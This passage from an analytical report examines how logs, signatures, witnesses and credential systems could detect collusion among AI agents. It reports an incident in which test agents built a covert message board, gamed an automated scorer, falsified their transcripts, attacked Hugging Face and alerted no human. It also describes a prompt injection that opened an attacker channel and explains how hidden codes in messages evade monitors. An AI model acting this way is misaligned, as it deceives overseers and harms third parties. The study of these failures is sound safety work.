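hash(*k*) = H(hash(*k* − 1) ‖ *k* ‖ content(*k*))

If someone alters entry 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 4. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. The operator of the log can do this within moments, so an outside party needs a copy of the latest hash. If the operator deletes one of Thursday's messages on Friday, a customer who holds Thursday's hash can prove it.

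Checking one entry against the latest hash in a chain requires all the entries in between. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the calculation has four steps:

1. Hash each entry to get h₁ to h₈.
2. Hash neighboring pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. Repeat with the results: h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈).
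4. Combine these into a single hash, the root: H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈).

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and an inclusion proof consisting of h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, hashes h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₂₃₄, and hashes h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈ to get a root. If this matches the root the auditor already has, entry 3 is in the log, and the auditor has confirmed it without seeing any other entry.

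Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries requires about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) proposes such logs for agents' actions and notes that Certificate Transparency already uses them for billions of website certificates. It also cites an earlier design that needed a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events.

But a missing ninth message would not affect any of these calculations, because the root of a tree with eight entries is valid even if the agents sent more than eight messages.

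### Messages that never reach the log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents, combines hash chains with Merkle trees to protect the events it receives. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) likewise treats completeness as a separate condition from integrity, because no field in a log can reveal an event that the agent never recorded.

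Records can have gaps without anyone intending to deceive. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records from coding-agent harnesses (the programs that run the model and its tools) and found 33 with missing or mislabeled entries that would mislead a reader. One harness, SWE-agent, produced 31 of the 33, mostly by dropping some of the model's tool calls.

An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In Zhao's main example, which is invented for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, and so does the mail gateway that all external email has to pass through. If an email appears only in the gateway's log, the agent failed to record it, and if it appears only in the agent's log, it may never have left the firm. Comparing the logs wouldn't reveal an email that bypassed both.

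The records also need enough detail for this comparison. Zhao points out that a current IETF draft on agent authorization lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, including the requested action but not its recipient. An auditor looking for collusion could tell from a record with only these fields that an agent had sent a message, but not to whom.

An auditor needs less of the record to prove a violation than to rule one out. One authentic email without the required approval disproves the firm's claim that every email was approved, even if half the log is missing, provided the list of approvals is complete for that period. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the record includes every email. Likewise, an auditor can prove from a single message that two agents agreed on prices, but can't rule out an agreement from an incomplete record.

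### PeerReview: logs that check one another

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a way to find omissions and other faults among computers whose owners may not trust one another. Every computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and several others act as its witnesses. The system works as follows:

1. The sender logs a message and attaches a signed copy of its log's latest hash, which commits it to that entry and everything before it.
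2. The receiver logs the message and returns an acknowledgment with a signed hash from its own log.
3. Each of them passes the other's signed hash to the other's witnesses.
4. The witnesses request the log and check that all the signed hashes belong to a single chain. This exposes a computer that keeps different logs for different partners.
5. The witnesses feed the logged inputs into a reference copy of the program and compare its outputs with the logged ones. If they differ, the signed log is evidence that anyone can verify.

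Suppose a server has ten units of storage and promises eight to one client and five to another. Each promise looks ordinary to the client that receives it, so neither client has reason to complain. The server's log has to contain both promises, because each client holds a signed hash that covers one of them. When a witness replays the log, the reference program refuses the second request, which exposes the server.

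PeerReview distinguishes between exposing a computer, which requires proof, and suspecting it because it hasn't answered. Haeberlen and colleagues prove three guarantees:

- If a computer never acknowledges a message from an honest one, every honest computer eventually suspects it permanently.
- If a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, directly or through other messages, every honest computer eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty accomplice. An accomplice is a computer that sent messages as a result of the original violation, so the guarantee doesn't promise to catch the whole group.
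- No honest computer ever exposes another honest one or suspects it permanently.

The last guarantee is much stronger than anything the voting systems for cars offer. Five computers can't get an innocent one exposed by making the same false accusation, because exposure depends on evidence from the accused computer's own signed log.

PeerReview can catch every such violation only if each computer, or at least one of its witnesses, is honest. If a tenth of all computers are dishonest and each computer has six randomly chosen witnesses, about one computer in a million will have only dishonest witnesses. This calculation assumes that one participant can't pose as many participants. Otherwise, an operator with thousands of agents could supply most of the witnesses.

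In one test, three computers in a shared email system tried to hide a stored item by claiming it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the computer that had stored the item and the one requesting it were never online at the same time.

### When both parties leave a message out

Suppose A's agent sends B's agent its price limit, and both are supposed to keep logs of this kind. What an auditor can find out depends on who leaves the message out:

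| A's log | B's log | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the message | Contains the message | A's agent sent it and B's agent received it |
| Omits it | Contains it, with A's signed hash | A's agent left it out |
| Contains it, with B's signed acknowledgment | Omits it | B's agent left it out |
| Contains it, without an acknowledgment | Omits it | Delivery failed, or B's agent ignored it |
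| Omits it | Omits it | Nothing |

In the last case, neither agent gives the other's signed hash to a witness, so both logs form perfect chains. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that PeerReview can't expose a telltale message between two faulty computers if it doesn't affect how the receiver behaves toward honest ones. They consider such faults of little practical relevance because the faulty computers are behaving correctly as far as honest ones can tell.

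That assumption is reasonable for a file server, where a secret message that never changes a file does no harm, but it is a poor one for an auction. After learning A's limit, B's agent doesn't bid. The rules allow this, and an agent could have many honest reasons for it. The supplier sees only permitted behavior and still loses $6,400. PeerReview checks whether each participant followed its program, and staying out of the auction doesn't violate a program that lets the agent decide whether to bid.

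### Replaying a language model

PeerReview can replay only deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same starting point and inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues could often make a program deterministic by logging whatever varied, such as the time of each event or the starting value of a random number generator. To test PeerReview on a file server, they had to change 467 lines of the operating system's code.

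Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an honest agent may give a different answer when a witness repeats its task. An operator could log the random choices along with the model's version and complete input, but in Zhou's replay tests, described earlier, some providers' models reproduced their outputs much more consistently than others. A witness that accepted small differences would also accept some false entries. Repeating the task also requires access to the model, which a company might not want to give to a competitor's witness.

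Even a perfect replay would confirm that the log was genuine without showing whether the agent should have written the message. In PeerReview, the reference program defines correct behavior. A language model can't serve as that standard, because a model that tends to collude will collude again when a witness replays it.

Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that some systems could keep the signed logs but replace replay with another check, such as one based on written rules. This suits agents better because a witness would not have to reproduce a purchasing agent's sentences to check whether it had discussed prices with a competitor, as long as the discussion was in the log.

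### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated through a channel that nobody had set up for that purpose. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had turned an internal service for software packages into a message board. Between July 8 and 13, they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

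Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI provided the data for the investigation and could redact non-public information from the report, but it didn't pay for the investigation.

Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way. They worked together to make an automated scorer pass them anyway, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The attack fits the definition of collusion as coordination toward an aim that conflicts with the principal's rules. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human. None did, and some saw no way to do so. This counts against premise 4, which relies on honest participants to report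 misconduct.

OpenAI trains its models to exchange messages through an official collaboration tool. Even a complete log of that tool, with every message correctly signed, would not have contained the board's messages, because the agents sent them through the package service.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving one another notes in the package service since May, and a team at the company noticed some of this activity around May 26. In late June, responders traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company rebuilt the service in early July after an outage. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new message board the next day.

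### What the stored messages revealed

The package service had kept the agents' messages, so investigators could reconstruct much of what happened. Wijk and colleagues worked with 1.2 million entries from the main board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. From these they could identify the agent that founded the board and see how it passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. The successor became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

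The investigators also used the two sets of records to estimate how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but the dataset covered only a bit over 90 percent of that activity because many transcripts had gaps.

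A sample from the board misses messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unapproved communication through the package service. Agents also passed some files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues believe these accounted for a small minority of relevant communication. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board but found no case where they succeeded.

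The transcripts were less reliable. At least 96 of those evaluated, roughly 7 percent, contained small falsifications that made it look as though the agent had run one command when it had run another. The falsifications the investigators found were obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the agents preparing them. The agents wanted to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caution that they could have missed subtler falsifications.

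OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

The material was difficult to understand because there was so much of it and the agents wrote in dense abbreviations. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they had other AI agents read most of the material and produce more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't catch for a while. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but weren't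 confident that they would have detected it. Auditors may therefore be unable to understand a large archive even if it is complete.

### What signatures would have added

If OpenAI had required signatures on its official collaboration tool, an auditor could have identified who sent each approved message, but nothing in the tool's log would have pointed to the board.

Signatures on requests to the package service would have been more useful. Until early July, many agents shared one credential for the service, and they chose their own names on the board. If each agent had signed its requests with its own key, investigators could have matched messages to agents without searching the transcripts. Someone would still have had to notice that some of the requests contained messages.

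The agents eventually began signing messages on their own. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents posted public keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. The keys weren't tied to approved identities, but they let an agent check whether two messages came from the same sender. Authentication can therefore help a coalition coordinate, since its members also need to know whose instructions they are following.

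Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's finally connected the agents to the attack. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. Although the agents had avoided the approved channel, Hugging Face's records still contained evidence of their actions.

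OpenAI has since restricted network access and extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it aims to apply wherever a model can use tools. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its own current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, a company can monitor the reasoning of only its own agents. If agents from two competing companies communicate through an outside website, each company may be able to read only its own agent's reasoning, and an outside auditor may not have access to either agent's.

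### Hidden meanings in ordinary messages

Even if a record contains every message, an auditor may not recognize what some of them mean. Suppose the two purchasing agents have agreed that a delivery message beginning with "Hello" means "I will bid" and one beginning with "Hi" means "I will stay out". The auditor can read both greetings but has no reason to connect them with the auction.

There is a mathematical limit to what any test on the text can achieve here. Let *P* be the probability distribution of ordinary messages in a given situation and *Q* the distribution of messages with hidden content. A test flags some set of texts, *R*. Its false alarm rate is *P*(*R*), the probability that an ordinary message falls in that set, and its detection rate is *Q*(*R*). If the two distributions are identical, then

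*Q*(*R*) = *P*(*R*) for every possible set *R*.

A test that flags 1 percent of ordinary messages will therefore flag exactly 1 percent of those with hidden content, which is no better than flagging messages at random. A more capable model or more computing power wouldn't help, because the two rates are equal for every test.

Colluding agents' messages may not match ordinary ones perfectly. If *δ* is the largest difference between *P*(*R*) and *Q*(*R*) over all sets *R* of messages, a test that flags the messages in *R* can catch at most *P*(*R*) + *δ* of the hidden messages. With *δ* at 0.02 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, that is at most 3 percent. But evidence can build up over many messages. For *n* independent messages, the limit on the difference rises to *nδ*, which reaches 1 after 50 messages and so no longer rules out reliable detection. If honest agents write "Hi" nine times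 out of ten and colluders only half the time, an auditor could notice after a few dozen messages.

In experiments, language models have hidden information in ordinary-looking text, though how well they did so varied with the model and the task. An operator can make this harder by having a separate program reword each message before delivery. Rewording would remove a code hidden in a greeting, but it couldn't remove one hidden in delivery dates or quantities without disrupting the business being discussed.

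### Comparing messages with actions

The limit applies to tests that examine only the text. An auditor can also compare the text with what the agents did afterwards. If B's agent began its messages with "Hi" before every auction it skipped and "Hello" before every auction it entered, the greetings would predict its decisions, even though each message looked normal.

Finding such a pattern requires many auctions. If each greeting and each decision were an independent coin toss, the chance that the two would match in all of ten auctions would be one in 1,024. But an auditor wouldn't know in advance to look at greetings, and a search through 10,000 independent features of the agents' wording would turn up about ten perfect matches by chance. Over 20 auctions, the same search would turn up only about 0.01 on average, so a perfect match would be strong evidence. The agents could hide the pattern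 by using a shared secret to change what the greetings mean from one auction to the next.

Auditors can also look for suspicious outcomes instead of examining messages. These include a loss to the team or a price far below what the bidders were willing to pay, although an honest mistake can also cause a low price. At OpenAI, the alarms in June and July came from effects of the agents' activity: a scan of the internal network, an outage and unusual requests to identity services. However, such effects may become visible only after the damage is done. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came on July 19.

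## Whether the scheme scales to large populations of agents

About 1,200 agents used the July 2026 message board over six days, and even at that scale the investigators had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. Premise 7 is that the scheme works for very large, open populations. That would require enough computing power to issue and check credentials, enough reviewers to follow up alarms, rules that cover very different participants, and institutions with the authority to run the scheme. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to supply.

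### Credentials for 300 million vehicles

At full capacity, the SCMS would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles, according to Brecht and colleagues. That is about 1,000 per vehicle, or an average of 9,500 a second. The largest public-key infrastructure they knew of, which serves payment cards, issued fewer than ten billion a year.

Most of the authorities in the design can exist in several separate instances, so the system can grow by adding more of them. Cars also don't have to generate and upload a public key for every certificate. They use a method called butterfly key expansion:

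1. The car picks a secret number, *a*, and sends the registration authority the value *A* = *aG*, together with a function, *f*. *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating *aG* from *a* is easy, but working backwards from *aG* to *a* is impractical.
2. For certificate number *i*, the registration authority calculates a public key, *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*.
3. The pseudonym authority picks a random number, *c*ᵢ, and certifies the public key *A* + *f*(*i*)*G* + *c*ᵢ*G*.
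4. The car receives *c*ᵢ in encrypted form and calculates the matching private key, *a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*ᵢ.

Multiplying this private key by *G* gives the public key in the certificate. Only the car knows *a*, so neither authority can work out its private keys. The authorities can keep producing weekly batches of certificates from one short request until the car stops collecting them for a long time. An agent that needed thousands of unlinkable names could get them the same way.

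There appears to be no reliable count of the world's AI agents. Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents are one of the few measured populations. *AI Identity* cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities at companies, where they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. These include the identities of ordinary programs and services, not only agents. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) projects that there may soon be trillions of agents.

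The number of agents a given capacity could serve depends mostly on how long each credential lasts. The table assumes that every agent runs all year and holds one credential at a time.

| Lifetime of a credential | Credentials per agent per year | Agents served by 300 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 105,120 | 2.9 million |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 34 million |
| 1 day | 365 | 822 million |
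| 1 week | 52 | 5.8 billion |

If each token lasted five minutes, the US vehicle system's planned capacity would be enough to issue tokens to about twice as many agents as Moltbook has. A trillion agents would need 350,000 times that capacity. But one system wouldn't have to issue all the tokens, because each company could issue them to its own agents under a longer-lasting company certificate.

Raskar and colleagues are more concerned about revocation. Automated services such as Let's Encrypt already issue website certificates within seconds, but the web's methods for revoking them work poorly even at today's scale. Short-lived tokens avoid much of this problem, but they lead to the larger numbers in the table.

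Checking signatures should be easier for agents than for cars. A car with 100 others in range may receive 1,000 signed messages a second. A language model often takes seconds to write one message, which may go to a single recipient. The security checks in the simulated organizations added almost no delay.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

Software can check signatures automatically, but a person usually has to decide whether an alarm about collusion is correct. Suppose agents on a platform hold a million conversations a day, of which 100 are collusive, and a detector catches 95 percent of the collusive conversations but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are correct. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the platform needs about 210 reviewers working eight hours a day.

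A second check can make flags on conversations much more reliable. Before any check, the odds that a conversation is collusive are 1 to 9,999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a collusive conversation as an honest one (0.95 / 0.01), so one flag raises the odds to 95 to 9,999. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a second flag multiplies the odds by 95 again, to 9,025 to 9,999, or a probability of about 47 percent.

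| Checks | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 210 |
| Two, independent | 90 | 100 | 47% | 4 |
| Two, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 106 |
| Three, independent | 86 | 1 | 99% | 2 |

The second check has to examine only about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, so it can use more time and compute on each one. However, each additional check misses a few more collusive conversations.

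The third row is a realistic worry because a second language model reading the same transcript will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. In the pump auction, for example, one program could read the agents' messages and another could compare the sale price with prices from earlier sales. Both programs could still be wrong about the same sale, because an approved joint bid might look suspicious in both the messages and the price.

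The number of false alarms grows with total traffic, and an operator can easily create more traffic. A coalition that started another million harmless conversations would add about 10,000 false alarms to the first check, and its colluding messages would be harder to find among them. The platform could limit how many conversations each operator starts, but only if it can tell which agents belong to the same operator.

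Looking for coalitions also means comparing agents with one another. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 agents and 500 billion for a million. Among a million agents, a coincidence with a one-in-a-billion chance for any given pair would still occur about 500 times. A car has to compare only the vehicles within radio range. An auditor could similarly compare only agents that bid in the same market, but would then miss favors exchanged between markets.

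Mistakes also do less harm in vehicle networks. A car that wrongly rejects a position message may receive another a tenth of a second later, whereas an agent that loses its credentials over a false alarm may lose a contract.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can act faster than people can intervene. They suggest circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which would pause trading automatically when, for instance, many sellers' prices move together. Circuit breakers would work for a few clear signals, but one connected to the detector in the example would interrupt 9,999 honest conversations a day. They also suggest a waiting period before a transaction becomes final, which would give reviewers time to act before the damage is done.

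### Certified devices and open-ended agents

Brecht and colleagues based their design on an analysis of 119 applications for vehicle radio and found that five types of certificate were enough for all of them. Two are for enrolling cars and roadside units, two are for cars' messages, and one is for roadside units' messages. ETSI defines separate report formats for the main types of vehicle message. Each message type takes a lot of work, but there are few types, and every manufacturer's cars use the same ones.

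Agents have no such fixed list. A purchasing agent might negotiate in plain English and connect to a new inventory tool later the same day. An AI may have written that tool. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship among tools on MCP servers rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. A body that certified each tool by hand would have trouble keeping up.

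Agents can also acquire new communication channels. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions caused an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, to set up a Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker through it. A monitor that covered only the agent's original channels would have missed those messages.

Companies can reduce this variety by agreeing on fixed message formats, but Reid and colleagues caution that two agents can still interpret the same field differently. If the supplier's agent takes "delivery" to mean dispatch and the buyer's agent takes it to mean arrival, a monitor might mistake a misunderstanding for a broken promise. A shared vocabulary would help, but somebody has to maintain it for every industry that uses it.

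Another option is to restrict what an agent can do. An agent that only extracts data from insurance claims can have a short list of tools and a fixed output format, which makes it about as easy to certify as a roadside unit. But companies often choose language-model agents because they can handle situations nobody planned for, and every restriction reduces that flexibility.

### How far V2X has got

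No known V2X deployment has come close to the 300 million vehicles in the US plan. The clearest public figure is from Europe, where Volkswagen had produced 2.3 million vehicles with the technology by December 2025, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) by CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. That is less than 1 percent of the US number, and some of these cars may not be sending messages, because the driver has to switch the system on. Most of the models offer it only as an option.

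European road operators have also installed equipment. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* reports that Germany's motorway company has equipped more than 1,000 roadworks trailers and that roadside units now cover Austria's whole motorway network.

The designers of the SCMS were preparing for a US federal rule, proposed in January 2017, that would have required the technology in new light vehicles. Eight years later, the country had its first "Day One Deployment District", in Atlanta, according to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). China held demonstrations in Shanghai the same year. From 2027, China's car safety ratings may include warnings triggered by V2X messages, and Europe is considering V2X for its ratings in 2029. Counts of equipped vehicles in the US and China are hard to find.

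5GAA still lists credential management among the obstacles to a full rollout. It is also unclear whether any misbehavior authority is investigating reports from ordinary traffic. In January 2026, ETSI's standard still described the European requirements for the reporting system as deferred.

Even an authority that received reports would have little guidance on how to respond. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) found no standards for choosing a remedy and proposed matching it to the severity of the misbehavior. Some faults might need only a software update, for example, while others would justify action against the car's certificates.

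V2X is therefore some evidence that a credential system can serve millions of participants, but hardly any evidence that investigation and revocation can work at that scale. Anyone who copied the vehicle scheme for an agent registry would have to work out for themselves how many investigators it needs and how often those investigators make mistakes.

### Who might issue agents' credentials

Someone would have to accredit the issuers of agent credentials, issue the credentials, and revoke them. Reid and colleagues conclude that the technical standards for decentralized credentials are mature but that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Their closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which became nearly universal among websites by making certificates free and automatic. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to set up an equivalent for agents, but none has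 taken this on.

Let's Encrypt also has an easier job than an issuer of agent credentials would. It confirms that an applicant controls a domain name, which a computer can test. An issuer of agent credentials might have to confirm who owns the agent, which model it runs and what it is allowed to do. A free, automatic service could probably check only a small part of this.

Companies that host agents can issue credentials to their own customers, but they have little reason to do so for agents that people run on their own computers. Reid and colleagues therefore expect many agents to have no verifiable identity. They also see a problem with revocation, because a decentralized system can't reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Such systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for agents that run for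 a long time. An agent that is always online should be able to renew its credential, though, as long as the issuer still exists and is willing.

Several standards bodies are working on parts of this. *AI Identity* assessed their progress in April 2026:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper with five focus areas for agent identity but no guidance on implementation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started a separate initiative on agent standards in February.
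- At the IETF, a draft called AIMS combined existing standards to cover an agent's credentials throughout its life. It was still an unfinished individual submission.
- The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, had proposed a procedure for on-behalf-of tokens. Its method for getting a person's consent relied on sending approval requests to the user, which *AI Identity* considers too slow for autonomous agents. A person who needed ten seconds per request could approve at most 360 an hour.

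These efforts concern how credentials should work. Even if all of them succeed, someone would still have to set up a body that investigates agents and revokes their credentials.

Payment companies may be the first to authenticate agents at scale, at least for purchases. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorize an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced similar services around the same time. Card companies already have contracts with banks and merchants, dispute procedures, and the power to block a payment. However, they see the payment but not the conversation that led to it, so two agents that agreed on a price beforehand would look like any other customers.

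### A company's own agents, a federation and the open internet

How much of the vehicle scheme would work depends heavily on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organization that governs every agent, several organizations that accept common rules, and an open environment with no central authority.

| | One company's agents | A federation of firms | The open internet |
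|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues credentials | The company | An issuer that all members accept | Many issuers, or none |
| What an auditor can read | Every channel the company controls and records | What the rules require members to share | Public messages and whatever participants volunteer |
| Who can exclude an agent | The company, which can also shut it down | The federation, from its own services | Each service, for itself |
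| Main weakness | Unrecorded channels | Members that profit from collusion | Nobody sees the whole population |

A company that runs all the agents can give each copy its own key, log its messages, examine its model's activations and stop it. It also has a reason to look for collusion, because it loses money if its coding agent and reviewing agent approve each other's bad work. OpenAI had both the control and the incentive in July 2026, yet its agents still found a channel that nobody was watching closely enough.

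Most deliberate use of several agents seems to fall into this category so far. In consultations with Australian industry, Reid and colleagues found that organizations rarely designed agents to coordinate. They had not yet seen an organization intentionally connect agents across several business functions. Coding tools that divide a task among sub-agents were an exception.

A federation might be an online marketplace where many companies' agents buy and sell. Reid and colleagues note that, unlike most other agent failures, collusion usually benefits the companies that run the agents, at customers' expense. A seller therefore has little reason to monitor its own agent for price fixing, so the marketplace's rules would have to require it. The rules could also require each member to sign a record of what its agents do and share it with the marketplace.

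The marketplace can then look for patterns that no single member could see, which may reveal coordination even when there are no suspicious messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that where two or three sellers competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent after they adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit channel for communicating.

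A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, so it may not investigate collusion very hard. It would also hold the confidential records of competing companies, and a leak could help them collude. An independent auditor with access to the records would reduce the conflict of interest but not the risk of a leak.

On the open internet, nobody can collect all the records. Reid and colleagues recommend that a company treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary, limit what its own agent can do, and connect only through services it trusts. These measures protect an agent from the agent it is dealing with, but they do not protect a supplier whose two bidders trust each other.

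### The case for and against a central authority

A central authority could find patterns spread across many marketplaces. Suppose two suppliers take turns winning ten contracts, one on each of ten marketplaces. Each auction looks ordinary on its own, and only somebody with access to all ten could notice the pattern. If one marketplace excluded an operator, a central authority could also stop that operator from joining another under a new name. Douceur showed that a large network generally needs a trusted issuer to limit each participant to one name.

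The US vehicle design handles investigations similarly. Brecht and colleagues allow several instances of the authorities that issue certificates, but the misbehavior authority is one of only three components that must be unique. The other two are the SCMS Manager, which sets policy, and the office that distributes the system's settings and lists of trusted certificates.

The objections to a central authority for agents are strong, however. A company whose agents lost their credentials everywhere might be unable to do business, whereas a car can still drive without its credentials. An attacker who took over the authority, or a government that pressured it, could revoke the credentials of any company's agents. The authority would also need access to the confidential messages of companies around the world, which are subject to different laws. *AI Identity* gives the example of an agent that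 meets the EU's transparency rules but breaks China's rules on labeling AI-generated content.

The authority would also receive more alarms than it could handle. If 100 marketplaces each had a million conversations a day, the detector from the earlier example would send it about a million false alarms daily.

Some of this power can be divided. In the SCMS, organizations called electors vote on which root certificate authorities to trust, and adding or removing one requires a quorum. Separate organizations also each hold part of the records needed to identify a car. An agent registry could adopt both arrangements, so that no single office could exclude a company or read everything about it.

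A more modest arrangement would centralize only operators' identities. Each marketplace would investigate its own agents and report confirmed violations to a shared registry, and the other marketplaces would decide whether to admit the operator. The registry wouldn't need to store any conversations, and one marketplace's wrong decision wouldn't automatically apply everywhere.

This would make it harder for a known offender to start again elsewhere, if the registry can find the real owner behind a new company. It would not catch the two suppliers with one contract on each of ten marketplaces, because no marketplace would have a violation to report. To find them, the marketplaces would have to compare bids from all suppliers, including the honest ones.
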